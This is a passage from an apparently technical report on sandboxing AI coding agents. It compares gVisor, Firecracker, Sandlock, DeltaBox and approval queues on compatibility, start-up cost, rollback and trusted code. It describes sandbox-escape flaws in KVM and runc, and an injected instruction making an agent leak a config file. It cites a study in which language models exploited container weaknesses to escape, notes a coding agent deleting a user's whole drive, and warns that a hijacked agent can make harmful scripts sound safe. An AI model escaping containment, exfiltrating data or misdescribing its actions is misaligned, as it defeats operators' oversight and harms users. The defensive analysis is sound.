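| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100% | 99.60% | 100% |
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

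About 13% of the cases failed even under runc, mostly because of unreliable tests, incomplete build environments or faults in the collections. Multi-SWE-RL cases failed often under every runtime because Tencent was still adapting its test system to that collection. Without the runc results, an engineer could have blamed gVisor for these failures.

To find the real incompatibilities, the engineers set aside cases that failed in both environments and differences caused by random noise. A language model then read the logs and source code of the remaining cases and wrote a report on the probable cause of each failure. The next step was to fix gVisor, change the test or adjust the environment, depending on the cause. The model analysed thousands of cases, and the engineers reviewed more than 100 representative ones in depth.

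Some of the failures came from small departures from Linux:

- gVisor's version of `poll`, a call that waits for activity on open files, changed a value that Linux leaves alone. As a result, the terminal program `tmux` kept a processor core 96.6% busy while doing nothing. After the repair, its use fell to zero.
- The file-synchronisation program Syncthing failed because gVisor lacked a call for copying part of a file. It also didn't send a notification when a program emptied an existing file.
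- Some programs looked for information files that Linux provides under `/proc` and `/sys` but gVisor didn't. These gaps were usually cheap to fill.

Many failures came from a few projects, so one fix could make hundreds of cases pass. By the time of the report, gVisor's developers had merged more than ten of Tencent's fixes into the main version. Tan and colleagues report that about 1.7% of all cases failed because of incompatibilities that they resolved.

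Other failures had causes outside gVisor. A test of the Android version of the email program Thunderbird often failed under gVisor because one part of the build tried to delete a folder while another was still writing to it. The same test failed in five of seven runs under runc. gVisor's slower system calls made the collision more likely, and splitting the build into two commands prevented it. Whatever the cause, when a test suite that usually passes on the developer's machine fails in the sandbox, the agent may start to repair code that isn't broken.

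After the fixes, gVisor passed slightly more cases than ordinary Linux. Because gVisor imitates Linux, it can't be more compatible with Linux programs than Linux itself, so the difference must come from unreliable tests or other variation between runs. That variation can also hide remaining faults. Based on the percentages for each collection, gVisor still passed about 90 fewer cases than runc in three collections and about 190 more in four others. On terminal-bench2, a collection of terminal jobs, two of the 89 cases still failed. The remaining incompatibility is probably well under 1% for this kind of work, but operators should expect to encounter it occasionally.

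The engineers had already chosen gVisor and published their account on its website, which is a reason for some caution, but they describe the failures in unusual detail. They don't cover speed or programs that use graphics processors.

### What a virtual machine cannot reach

Task B fails in a virtual machine because the fault may exist only on the real server. The operator can copy `/srv/shop` into the guest, and the copy will probably fail in the same way if the cause is a bad line in `server.conf`. But the copy won't reproduce a full disk, a stuck process or another machine that has stopped responding. Even if the agent finds the fault in the copy, someone still has to apply the repair to the real server.

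A container shares the host's kernel but has the same difficulty, because an agent inside it can't see the host's processes. The operator could share the log folder, the configuration and the host's list of processes, and let the container control the host's services, but the agent would then have most of the powers that the container was supposed to withhold. In gVisor, the agent could edit the real `server.conf` in a shared folder, but it would see only the processes in gVisor's own table and couldn't restart the web server.

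Sandlock permits more of this task because the programs it confines run directly on the server's kernel. Once the operator grants access to the right paths, an agent can read the real logs and edit the real file. Restarting the service needs more setup because Sandlock can prevent programs from signalling processes outside the sandbox, and Linux lets an unprivileged program install a seccomp filter only after it gives up the ability to gain extra rights through tools such as `sudo`. The simplest solution is probably for a trusted program outside the sandbox to restart the service after the edit.

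#### Logins, settings and files

Even for task A, a new virtual machine lacks much of what a developer's own computer has, such as installed tools, shell settings and logins to other services. Prasakis asked about these obstacles in the survey he published in October 2026. Of the 80 respondents, 68 used AI coding agents. Of those, 26 (38%) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one.

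Of the 33 current and former sandbox users, 8 complained about having to set up tools, settings and logins from scratch, 8 had difficulty getting network ports to work, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the host. But 9 of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Among those who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had never considered it, so inconvenience can't fully explain the low rate of use.

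In this informal sample, a third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis believes that real use is lower than 38%. But the wording of the question may have lowered the figure, since seven of the people who had "never used" a sandbox said that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. Counting them as users would raise the share to 33 of 68, or 49%.

Newer products remove some of these obstacles. SideKernel, which Prasakis built, keeps the agent's login outside the virtual machine and adds it to requests as they leave. When a program in the guest opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes that port available on the Mac. Prasakis compared five such sandboxes in 23 tests of what they could do. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. He was judging his own product, but he set the criteria beforehand and published them.

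In all five sandboxes tested, a program watching a shared file in the guest received no notification when someone edited that file on the Mac. A tool that reruns a project's tests after every saved change would therefore miss edits the developer makes on the Mac.

Some work requires the host's own operating system. SideKernel's guest runs Linux, so an agent in it can't test a native Mac application. Seatbelt, the rule system that Claude Code uses on Macs, doesn't have this limitation because programs under it still run on macOS.

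#### Graphics processors and virtual machines inside virtual machines

An agent that trains or tests machine-learning models may need a graphics processor. Fly.io's *What Is a Firecracker microVM?* lists only a few devices for Firecracker's guests, and a graphics processor isn't among them.

Larger virtual machines can offer better access to devices, because the host can assign an entire physical device to a guest, a method called PCI pass-through. Agache and colleagues say Amazon's standard virtual servers use it, but in 2020 they judged that hardware couldn't yet support it for thousands of short-lived machines. Tan and colleagues say gVisor supports graphics processors better than microVMs do, but they give no test results.

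A virtual machine also needs a host that permits it. Running one inside a rented cloud server usually requires nested virtualization, which some providers don't offer and others have withdrawn. The training site iximiuz Labs switched it off after serious vulnerabilities in KVM and the Linux kernel, which made its Firecracker course unavailable, according to the site's *Run Your Second Firecracker microVM*.

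The alternative is to rent a whole physical machine. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) reports that Amazon charges more than $4 an hour for its cheapest physical machine and less than one cent for its smallest virtual server. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since a physical machine can hold many sandboxes, but a team that needs only a few would pay for capacity it doesn't use. Tencent's engineers gave this cost as a reason for choosing gVisor, which runs in ordinary rented servers. AWS's newer Nitro Sandboxes don't need nesting.

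### What it costs to start a sandbox

Published start-up times for Firecracker differ almost twentyfold. Its specification, as quoted in the blog post *Firecracker: start a VM in less than a second* (2021), allows at most 125 milliseconds, while Moore and Zenla measured 2.4 seconds. They work for Edera, which sells a competing system, but most of the difference probably comes from what each figure includes.

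The 125 milliseconds run from when Firecracker, already running and configured, receives the command to start the guest to when the guest's kernel starts its first program, `/sbin/init`. The guest then has a working kernel, but the agent has no shell or tools yet. Agache and colleagues used a similar end point in their own tests, where the first program only signaled that it had started.

Edera's clock runs from the start of the virtual machine until a container is running inside it. It therefore also includes the work of the software that prepares and starts the container. It doesn't include the download of the container's files, which were already on the machine. Moore and Zenla reported these averages of five runs:

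| System | Start-up time |
| --- | --- |
| Docker | 572 ms |
| gVisor | 684 ms |
| Edera, without the processor's virtualization features | 1,121 ms |
| Kata Containers | 1,913 ms |
| Firecracker | 2,422 ms |
| Edera, with the processor's virtualization features | 2,517 ms |

An agent that works in a container inside a virtual machine will have a startup time close to Edera's figure. Starting the agent's tools directly from the guest's first program could bring that time closer to Firecracker's figure, if the kernel is as minimal as the one Amazon tested.

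The exact start-up times may be unreliable. In a test of processor speed, Edera's Firecracker setup reached only half of Docker's result, which Moore and Zenla blame on poor use of the four virtual processors. The setup may also have slowed Firecracker's start-up. Docker started faster on Edera's own system (381 milliseconds) than on plain Linux (572 milliseconds), and they don't explain why. Edera has an interest in the result, but it doesn't seem to have hidden its weakest figure, which shows one version of its product starting more slowly than Firecracker.

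The ranking of start-up times can reverse depending on what is timed. Wang and Zheng list approximate start-up times of 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker. In Edera's measurements, Docker is the fastest of the three, and Firecracker takes more than four times as long as Docker. Wang and Zheng's figure for Firecracker presumably covers only the boot of the virtual machine.

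For a long job, speed after start-up matters more. Moore and Zenla also timed compiling a Linux kernel, which is closer to task A than an empty container is. They found Edera 5% slower than Docker, 52% faster than Kata and 59% faster than gVisor. The build needed so much memory that they couldn't run it in their Firecracker setup.

#### Two hundred short commands

Suppose an agent runs 200 short commands during a session. The cost of starting sandboxes depends mainly on how many of them it starts.

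| Arrangement | Calculation | Total start-up time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new Sandlock sandbox for each command | 200 × 6 ms | 1.2 seconds |
| A new container for each command | 200 × 300 ms | 60 seconds |
| A new Firecracker machine with a container for each command | 200 × 2.4 s | 8 minutes |
| One container for the whole session | 1 × 300 ms | 0.3 seconds |
| One Firecracker machine with a container for the whole session | 1 × 2.4 s | 2.4 seconds |

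With one sandbox for the whole session, even Edera's Firecracker figure comes to 12 milliseconds per command. This excludes the time to start each command inside the running sandbox, a delay that every arrangement has in some form. The difference between 6 and 300 milliseconds matters only to an operator who wants a new sandbox for every command.

The extra minute is more noticeable with a faster model. According to Wang and Zheng, a model call takes between 0.1 and 10 seconds. If the agent makes one call before each command, 200 calls take between 20 seconds and 33 minutes. A minute spent on new containers would be most of the total wait with the fastest model and about 3% with the slowest.

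A cloud provider can also start sandboxes before customers request them. Amazon's Lambda service keeps a pool of Firecracker machines ready because even 125 milliseconds is too long when a customer is waiting. Agache and colleagues calculate the size of the pool with Little's law, a rule from queueing theory, by multiplying the number of new machines per second by the seconds each takes to start. At eight new machines a second, the pool needs one spare machine on average if start-up takes 0.125 seconds, and about 19 if it takes 2.4 seconds. Spare machines occupy memory while they wait.

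A sandbox kept for a whole session carries files and background processes from one command to the next. This lets an agent use tools it has just installed, but it also preserves anything a malicious package left behind. Network permissions carry over too, unless the sandbox can change them while it runs, as Sandlock can.

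## What happens to the changes an agent makes

A sandbox that an agent keeps for a whole session accumulates changes, and the operator will want to keep only some of them. The operator can discard a change along with the sandbox, restore a snapshot taken before the change, store the change separately and commit it later, or hold the agent's request until a person approves it. The table shows how each option affects the edit to `server.conf`.

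| Treatment | What the agent's program gets | What happens to the real file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discard | A successful write to a private copy | Nothing |
| Restore a snapshot | A successful write, which a later restore erases | Nothing |
| Capture and commit | A successful write to a separate copy | It changes when the user accepts the edit |
| Hold for approval | No answer yet, or an invented one | It changes when a person approves the request |

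A program that writes to a copy gets real results and can keep working, and a person can judge the outcome afterwards. If the operator holds the request instead, a person decides before any change is made, but the program has to work without the result.

Virtual machines make it easy to discard an agent's changes or restore an earlier state, because one disk image contains all the changes. With system-call interception, the controller can identify the file or command each request concerns, which makes it easier to capture changes or hold them.

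### Snapshots of disks and of memory

Deleting a virtual machine's disk image removes the agent's useful changes along with the harmful ones. If the agent spends an hour installing tools and then wrecks the project, its operator would rather restore the disk to its state five minutes earlier than start again.

A disk snapshot preserves the files as they were at one moment. The host stops writing to the disk image and stores every block that changes afterwards in a second file. To restore the files, the host discards the second file. A memory snapshot preserves the running programs. The monitor pauses the guest, saves its memory and the state of its processors and simulated devices, and then lets it continue. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a sandbox with fast rollback, points out that Firecracker's snapshots cover the memory but not the disk. The operator has to save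 the disk separately, at the same moment.

Restoring only the files leaves running programs in their changed state, which is easy to miss. Suppose an agent has copied the shop's web server into a virtual machine, raised the timeout from 30 to 60 seconds and restarted the server. The change doesn't help, so the agent restores the old files. The disk now holds `timeout = 30`, but the server read its configuration when it started and still runs with 60. If the agent measures response times now, it will attribute the results to the wrong setting. Restoring only the memory is just as bad, because the files on disk then no longer match what the programs hold in memory.

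Some well-known coding agents, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, restore files but not running programs. They reset the repository with Git, a program that tracks versions of files. An agent can restore running programs as well by starting from the beginning and repeating every command. This took 14.2 seconds on average in a test by Dong and colleagues. About half of that time was spent repeating commands, and nearly all the rest was spent restarting the agent and reloading its indexes.

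### DeltaBox

Dong and colleagues, who work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, built DeltaBox for agents that go back constantly. Such an agent tries a repair, runs the tests, returns to an earlier point and tries a different repair from there, so that its attempts form a tree. In searches of this kind, an average of 12.2% of the agent process's memory and about 0.005% of the file data changed from one step to the next. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes. It runs inside a Firecracker virtual machine:

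1. The agent finishes an action and waits for the model's next reply. DeltaBox freezes the layer of the file system that holds recent changes and puts an empty layer on top. Later edits go into the new layer.
2. The agent's process makes a copy of itself with `fork`, a system call that duplicates a process but lets both copies share memory until one of them changes it. DeltaBox keeps the duplicate frozen as a template.
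3. In the background, CRIU, a tool that writes running processes to disk, saves a second copy in case DeltaBox later has to drop the template to free memory.
4. To go back, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches to the file layers of the chosen checkpoint and forks the template. The new process continues from the instruction after the checkpoint.

The researchers compared DeltaBox with five other ways of saving and restoring both files and processes. They used recorded searches for fixes for bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems.

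| Method | Average checkpoint | Average restore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the files, repeat the commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| Firecracker memory snapshot plus disk snapshot | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CRIU plus copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox, which saves whole virtual machines | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B, which saves whole virtual machines | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

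DeltaBox's checkpoint adds no delay because it runs while the agent is waiting for the model. A restore takes 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 milliseconds if DeltaBox has dropped the template.

An average search made 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores. At E2B's speed, these take about 40 seconds per search, while DeltaBox's restores take a twentieth of a second in total. In a replay of 12 searches on three of the systems, E2B spent 41.5% of its running time on saving and restoring, CubeSandbox 46.3% and DeltaBox between 1 and 2%. A developer who restores a sandbox only twice in an afternoon would barely notice the difference.

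DeltaBox is fast partly because it restores less than E2B and CubeSandbox, which bring back an entire guest, including its kernel. DeltaBox restores processes and files inside a guest that keeps running, and its checkpoints leave out the guest kernel and any files outside the task's repository. It is therefore good for undoing an agent's mistakes but poor for cleaning up after an attack, because malicious code that had taken over the guest kernel would still be there after the rollback.

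Fast checkpoints also help with task A, the library upgrade, where tests leave caches and temporary files that can affect the next run. DeltaBox can make a checkpoint before the tests, record their result and then restore the checkpoint, which removes everything the tests left except the recorded result.

To save memory, DeltaBox can skip the process checkpoint after read-only commands such as `cat` and `grep`. Its list of these commands includes `find`, a risky entry that also appears in Shannot's profile. Including it does less harm here, because DeltaBox still records any files the command changes, and the changes stay inside a virtual machine.

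### How finished work leaves a virtual machine

The agent's good changes eventually have to get out of the sandbox. A shared folder is the most convenient route, but if the agent can write to it, every change is made directly on the host's disk. Neither deleting the virtual machine nor restoring its snapshot then brings back the old versions. Git can restore what the developer has committed, but not uncommitted work or a settings file that Git ignores.

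An agent in a virtual machine can damage only the host files shared with it. Techzine reports that Antigravity, Google's coding agent, accidentally deleted the entire contents of a user's D drive. If the agent had been running in a virtual machine with access to only one project folder, the same command could have deleted that project but nothing else on the drive.

The agent can instead work on a private copy and hand over a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and add. Nothing changes on the host until the developer applies the patch. A patch also leaves out any Git hooks the agent has planted, because Git doesn't track them. The developer still has to read the patch, since code hidden in a test file will run on the host as soon as someone runs the tests there.

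A pull request does the same job through a hosting service such as GitHub. The agent uploads its version as a separate branch, and the main version stays the same until someone merges the two. Reviewers can discuss the change, and the service can test it automatically. But the agent needs network access and usually a login, and the upload is a side effect on another company's computer. A project may be set up to run new code as soon as it arrives.

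For task A, a patch or pull request contains every change that should be kept. For task B, the repair of a live web server, it contains only the corrected line, and somebody still has to install that line and restart the server.

### Capturing changes and committing them

System-call interception lets an agent work on a copy of the files without a virtual machine. The sandboxed program reads the real files, and the first time it changes one, the controller or the kernel gives it a separate copy of that file. Sandlock uses this technique, called copy-on-write, to keep an agent's edits out of the real files until the user commits or discards them.

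The user reviews a list of changed files after the tests have run on the edited copies, which is easier than judging each `write` call as it happens.

How much data is copied when an agent first changes a file depends on the file system. Dong and colleagues changed 4 kilobytes in files of various sizes. On ext4, a common Linux file system, the first change copied the whole file. On XFS, with a feature that lets two files share their unchanged blocks, the first change copied only the blocks that differed. This difference hardly matters for source code, but it could for a large database file.

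The real files may also change while the agent works on its copies. If a colleague edits `server.conf` during the run, a commit that overwrites the file will erase the colleague's work. In BranchFS, a research system that Dong and colleagues describe, the first to commit wins when several agents work side by side. An operator also needs a rule for conflicts between an agent's changes and a person's.

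A sandbox that saves an agent's edits in a capture folder can capture only changes to files. It must either refuse actions such as restarting a service or sending a message, or let them happen.

### A configuration test that must run before the restart

A careful script for task B would do three things:

1. Change the timeout in `server.conf`.
2. Run the web server's configuration test, a command that checks the file for errors without loading it.
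3. Restart the server if the test passes, or put the old file back if it fails.

With an approval queue, the test hasn't run yet when the script needs its result. The controller can pause the script until a person approves the test, or it can return a fake result and let the script continue. If the fake result is a success, the script issues the restart command, and the reviewer sees the whole plan without knowing whether the new file is valid. After a fake failure, the script restores the old file, so the reviewer sees a plan that makes no net change.

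The *Usage Guide* for Shannot, the tool built for such repairs, describes a dry run that captures a script's commands without executing them. The guide's example script continues from one captured command to the next, so it must receive an invented result for each, but the guide doesn't specify what that result is.

Shannot's *Execution Module* states that approved operations run on the host, and that a remote server executes the session in its own PyPy sandbox. This suggests, at least for remote servers, that Shannot runs the script a second time with the approved commands enabled. In that case the configuration test gives a real result on the second run, and the script restarts the server only if the test passes. If the test fails, the script may try to run commands that nobody has reviewed, because the dry run never reached them. If Shannot instead worked through its list of captured commands,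 it would restart the server even after a failed test.

The test also has to read the edited configuration. Approved commands run outside the sandbox and read the real disk, so if Shannot wrote the captured edit to disk only after the script had finished, the test would check the old configuration and pass. Putting the test on the list of automatically approved commands has the same problem, because during the dry run the edit exists only in Shannot's record. An operator can check whether the test reads the new configuration by approving a script with a deliberately broken one on a spare server.

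Sandlock handles the test better because the test runs inside the sandbox as an ordinary program. It reads the captured edit and gives a real result while the live file is still unchanged. The restart must wait until the user has committed the edit, and a trusted program has to carry it out. This seems the best arrangement for this script, provided the operator has given the test access to the other files it reads.

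In a virtual machine, the script runs to the end, with a real test and restart, but on a copy of the server. The copy may lack a security certificate that the configuration refers to, or the live machine may have another program on the port that the web server needs. A pass on the copy is therefore good evidence that the file contains no typing errors, but weaker evidence that the live server will start.

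#### When the agent has to experiment

Sometimes the agent can only find the fault by trying things. In an online discussion of Shannot, one commenter objected that an agent saves a lot of time if it can install a package, see that it doesn't help and move on without waiting for permission. Shannot's developer, corv, replied that the agent can read logs and inspect services freely and has to wait only when it wants to change something. But the developer conceded that an agent can't try out a package and undo the installation by itself, and that a virtual machine is probably better for this. The developer suggested combining Shannot with a virtual machine, so that the agent tests its ideas in the virtual machine and a person approves the resulting change to the live server.

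Before Shannot makes approved changes, it saves the original content of each file, which `shannot rollback` can restore. If someone has edited a file since, the rollback stops unless the user forces it. For deletions of more than 100 files or 50 megabytes, Shannot keeps only part of the content, so a full restore is impossible. Rollback also restores only files, so the live server would keep running with the rejected timeout until someone restarted it. DeltaBox avoids this mismatch between disk and memory.

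### How well people review requests

An approval queue's effectiveness depends on how well the reviewer judges the requests. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts, but that rate alone doesn't show how careful they were. If 93% of an agent's requests are sensible, a perfect reviewer will approve 93% of them, and so might someone who refuses 7% at random. To distinguish between these reviewers, an experimenter would have to plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how many each reviewer approves.

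Anthropic's other figure is an 84% fall in permission prompts after it introduced a sandbox. Fewer prompts should leave a user more attention for each, but the figure measures interruptions, not mistakes. In Anthropic's internal exercise with a malicious prompt, the employee started the theft by running the prompt, and a reviewer who trusts the text in front of them can fail in the same way.

With Shannot, a person makes one decision per script. If an agent needs 200 commands and writes them in scripts of ten, the person makes 20 decisions instead of 200, though each takes longer. Shannot also colours the commands by risk.

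A script can also include a description of its purpose. If the agent writes the description, a hijacked agent can make a harmful script sound safe, so the reviewer should judge the commands and the changed lines instead.

The reviewer also needs to be available. A pending Shannot session expires after an hour, so a repair the agent proposes at midnight will be gone by morning. A program saved in a Monty snapshot can wait until then, but the live server changes overnight, and when the program resumes it may act on what it read at midnight.

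An administrator can judge a proposed restart far better after seeing a test result. If an agent asks to restart the shop's server after changing one line and passing the configuration test, most administrators could decide in seconds. If a queue collects the edit, the test and the restart before any of them has run, the administrator has to predict the test result.

### Scripts that stop halfway

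Suppose a controller answers each request as it arrives, and it allows the edit to `server.conf` but refuses the restart. The server keeps running with the old timeout while the file on disk contains the new one. If the new line contains an error, nobody may notice until the machine reboots months later and the web server fails to start.

Partial execution occurs when a script stops but its earlier effects remain. It can result from a refusal or from a crash, such as the one an unsupported operation causes in PyPy's older sandbox.

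*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the whole program before any of it runs. In LACUNA, a programming system from the Swiss university EPFL, a developer writes a call that describes a task and states the type of result it must produce, such as a whole number. The model answers with code in the Scala language. The compiler then checks that the code uses only the variables and functions available at that point, passes the functions the right kinds of values, and returns the required type. If the check fails, none of the code runs, and the model gets the compiler's error messages and tries again.

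In one LACUNA example, an account holds 100, and the model has to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model writes a line that subtracts 50 and then one that returns a sentence instead of a number. LACUNA rejects both lines, and the balance stays at 100. A system that detected the error only when it reached the second line would already have changed the balance to 50. If the model then retried the task, it would subtract 50 a second time.

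The drawback is that many programs fail the check. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the programs, the compiler rejected 8.6% of them on a benchmark of difficult research questions and 22.4% in simulated conversations with retail customers. The model needed an average of 7.1 rewrites per retail task. For the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the compiler rejected 3.2% of programs on the retail tasks but 89% on a set of telecommunications tasks, where most of the model's turns made no progress.

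LACUNA also completed fewer tasks. On 392 customer-service tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That is a difference of about 55 tasks, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check, because the model also had to write Scala, which they suspect models have seen less of than Python. The weaker model solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls.

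The guarantee covers only rejected programs. A program that passes the check can still stop halfway because a server doesn't answer, and its earlier effects remain. The compiler also can't predict the result of a configuration test. Zhao and colleagues say that a program with the right types can do the wrong thing. They also recommend a compiler setting that forbids starting other programs, so the repair script would need ready-made functions for the test and the restart, much like Monty's host functions.

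A checkpoint lets the operator recover from failures that a compiler can't detect in advance. The operator saves the sandbox before the script starts and restores it if the script stops early for any reason. DeltaBox reduces the overhead enough to do this for every script, and a capture folder does the same for files when the user aborts. Neither method can undo actions the script has already taken on another machine.

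### Messages, payments and deletions on other machines

If an agent emails a customer, pays an invoice or deletes a record from a cloud database, restoring the sandbox does not undo the action. System-call interception cannot undo it either once the controller has let the request through.

A restore can even make things worse. DeltaBox's restored process has no memory of anything that happened after the checkpoint, including the payment. Unless someone informs the agent, it may well pay the invoice again. Dong and colleagues distinguish requests that are safe to repeat, such as package downloads and calls to a language model, from those that change something on another machine, such as database writes. DeltaBox simply repeats the safe ones after a restore. For the others, they say, the sandbox needs cooperation from outside, and they name three forms:

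- **Transactions.** The remote service accepts a change provisionally and makes it final only when the client commits. Many databases can do this, but they usually can't keep a transaction open for hours, because it may block other users.
- **Deferred outputs.** A trusted program keeps the message in an outbox and sends it after the operator commits the rest of the agent's work.
- **Compensating actions.** A later action offsets the earlier one, as a refund offsets a payment. The recipient has still seen the payment, and the only remedy for a mistaken email is another email.

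Deferring works well when the agent's code needs no reply. The outbox can truthfully report that it has accepted an email for delivery, and the code can continue. A payment is harder to defer because later steps may need the confirmation number, in which case the code has to wait, as the repair script has to wait for its configuration test. If a deletion is deferred, the record will still appear in the next search unless the trusted program hides it.

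The trusted program must also be able to identify what it is holding. A controller that intercepts system calls receives encrypted bytes bound for a network connection, and if it holds them back, the connection eventually times out. A call to a host function such as `send_email(to, text)` is much easier to delay, because the request arrives as an address and a text. With a virtual machine, the operator can get the same effect by keeping the mail login outside the guest and making an outbox service the only way to send anything. Either way, the operator has to set this up separately for each service the agent uses.

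The operator also needs a record of what left the sandbox, stored where a restore can't affect it. If the only log of a payment is on the sandbox's own disk, restoring an earlier snapshot erases it. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that outside commitments such as a half-finished purchase must stay traceable to whatever authorised them. They reviewed 435 works and found that researchers have focused more on storing and retrieving an agent's information than on recovering from errors in it, and their heading for rollback is "the rarest capability".

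## What gets out through faults and through open channels

Restoring a snapshot can't bring back data that has already left the sandbox. Suppose the database password in the shop's `server.conf` turns up on a stranger's website. Hostile code may have exploited a fault in the sandbox and read a file that the operator never shared. The sandbox may also have worked as intended. In that case, the operator gave the agent the file for its job and network access to install a package, and an injected instruction made the agent send the file out. Improving the sandbox's trusted code would prevent the first kind of leak, but not the second, which uses only access the operator allowed.

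News reports tend to use "escape" both for what gets out through a fault and for what gets out through an open channel. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorts the year's headlines into four groups, including exploited containment and misconfigured tests. It places the weak point in ordinary infrastructure for three of the four.

### The trusted code of each design

A fault in a sandbox matters if the sandboxed code can trigger it. The designs differ in which code handles hostile input and in what can still stop an attacker who takes over that code.

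| Design | Code that handles the agent's input | What remains after a takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firecracker virtual machine | The processor's virtualization features, KVM, Firecracker's simulated devices | After Firecracker, the jailer's restrictions; after KVM, nothing |
| Container | The host kernel, behind a filter | Nothing |
| Sandlock | The host kernel, behind Landlock and a filter; the supervisor | After the kernel, nothing; after the supervisor, the limits of a user account |
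| gVisor | The Sentry, and the part of the host kernel that catches calls | After the Sentry, its filter and the host kernel |
| PyPy's sandbox | The interpreter and the controller | The limits of a user account |
| Monty | The interpreter and the host functions | The limits of a user account |

Prasakis argues that an agent in a microVM can't reach the host's kernel and would have to escape through the monitor. This is only partly true on Linux, because KVM is part of the host kernel and handles every exit from the guest. The jailer still restricts an attacker who takes over Firecracker, but one who takes over KVM is in the kernel that enforces those restrictions and can lift them. Firecracker's small size reduces the danger from the monitor but not from KVM.

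A container requires trusting the most code, including every part of the host kernel that the system-call filter leaves open and the program that starts the container, such as runc. Sandlock also relies on the host kernel, and its supervisor must guard against a race in which the sandboxed program changes a system call's arguments after the supervisor has checked them.

gVisor puts the Sentry in front of the kernel, but the Sentry still makes host calls of its own, which since 2023 have included opening files. An operator who chooses gVisor's KVM method adds KVM to the trusted code. The Stack reports that OpenAI chose microVMs over both alternatives, on the reasoning that one kernel exploit could defeat a container and two exploits in a row could defeat gVisor.

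With PyPy, a mistake in the controller can be as serious as one in the interpreter. If the controller matches paths carelessly, it may return the wrong file even though the interpreter works correctly. In Monty, the host functions carry the same risk. Pydantic tests the interpreter for all its users, but each operator writes their own host functions, and perhaps nobody else reads them.

Where a check runs also matters. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant that runs on the user's machine, and three similar agents. In all four, the code that controls access to files has the same rights as the code that processes untrusted input, so an attacker who takes over the input code could switch off the check. PyPy's sandbox avoids this by running the controller in a separate process, and Monty's host functions also run outside the interpreter's process.

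Every design relies on the processor being secure. System-call interception can't reliably prevent the timing leaks that led AWS to turn off core sharing in Lambda, because a program can often measure time without making a system call. Monty's operator can at least turn off the program's access to the clock.

### Flaws published from 2024 to 2026

Most publicly reported flaws in widely used software get a CVE number, an identifier in a shared catalogue. The KVM ratings in the table below come from Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* and *CVE-2026-64284*, and the runc rating comes from runc's maintainers.

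| Component that failed | Flaw | Severity | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KVM, memory management on Intel and AMD processors | CVE-2026-53359, "Januscape" | Important | Linux updates of 4 July 2026 |
| KVM, memory management for nested virtual machines | CVE-2026-64561, "Zapscape" | Allows control of the host, according to its finder | Linux update, by August 2026 |
| KVM, record of changed guest memory | CVE-2026-64284 | Moderate | Linux update, by July 2026 |
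| runc, which starts containers | CVE-2024-21626 | High | Version 1.1.12, January 2024 |
| Monty's interpreter | Found in the bounty of spring 2026 | Broke the sandbox | Version 0.0.16 |

The Januscape flaw had been in KVM for 16 years, despite the heavy use that had helped persuade Firecracker's developers to trust Linux's components. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* warned the university's administrators about it in July 2026, when a demonstration was public but nobody knew of a real attack.

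Januscape endangers hosts that let untrusted guests run virtual machines of their own, a feature called nested virtualization. The Hacker News (2026) advises administrators who can't update at once to turn it off. Januscape didn't affect hosts with Arm processors, but they had a separate KVM flaw, CVE-2026-46316. Zapscape also depends on nested virtualization, according to an August report in The Hacker News (2026). None of the three tasks (the library upgrade, the server repair and the API summary) needs a virtual machine inside the agent's own, so an operator with physical machines loses little by turning the feature off. An operator who runs microVMs inside a rented server does need it, and depends on the cloud provider to repair such flaws quickly.

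In both cases the attacker must already have full rights in the guest. Docker lets an agent work as root in its sandbox, which is reasonable if the only danger is a mistake. But it also gives an attacker with a KVM exploit the rights that the exploit requires.

### Why the number of flaws doesn't rank the designs

KVM has the most entries in the table, but that doesn't make virtual machines the weakest design, because some CVEs cover very minor problems. NVD's *CVE-2026-53345* (2026) counts as one flaw, just as Januscape does, but it covers a change that stops KVM from printing a warning in a case where the warning was "effectively a false positive".

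Severity ratings don't settle whether an agent could escape, either. OSV's *CVE-2026-64284* (2026) rates the flaw in KVM's record of changed memory High, at 7.1 out of 10, while Red Hat rates it Moderate, partly because an attacker first needs access to a guest. A sandboxed agent already has that access because its code runs in the guest. But the flaw threatens data in the virtualized environment rather than control of the host, so even the higher score is weak evidence that an agent could escape.

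The biggest difficulty in comparing flaw counts is that some software gets far more use and scrutiny than the rest. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 CVEs in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, 5 of them critical and 41 high. By May 2026 it was the sixth most popular project on GitHub by stars, so many people had reason to look for flaws in it. Cloud companies depend on KVM, and security researchers study it closely. PyPy's sandbox has few users and no active maintainer, so a short list of known flaws might only mean that nobody has looked, and a flaw that someone did find might never be fixed.

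A fair ranking would need equally skilled attackers to spend equal time on each design. Public bounties like Monty's would help, but Monty's gave only one result for one early version.

Operators also make mistakes that never get a CVE number. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested leading language models in container sandboxes with deliberately added weaknesses. The models could identify and exploit these weaknesses, most reliably the common configuration mistakes.

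### Egress rules

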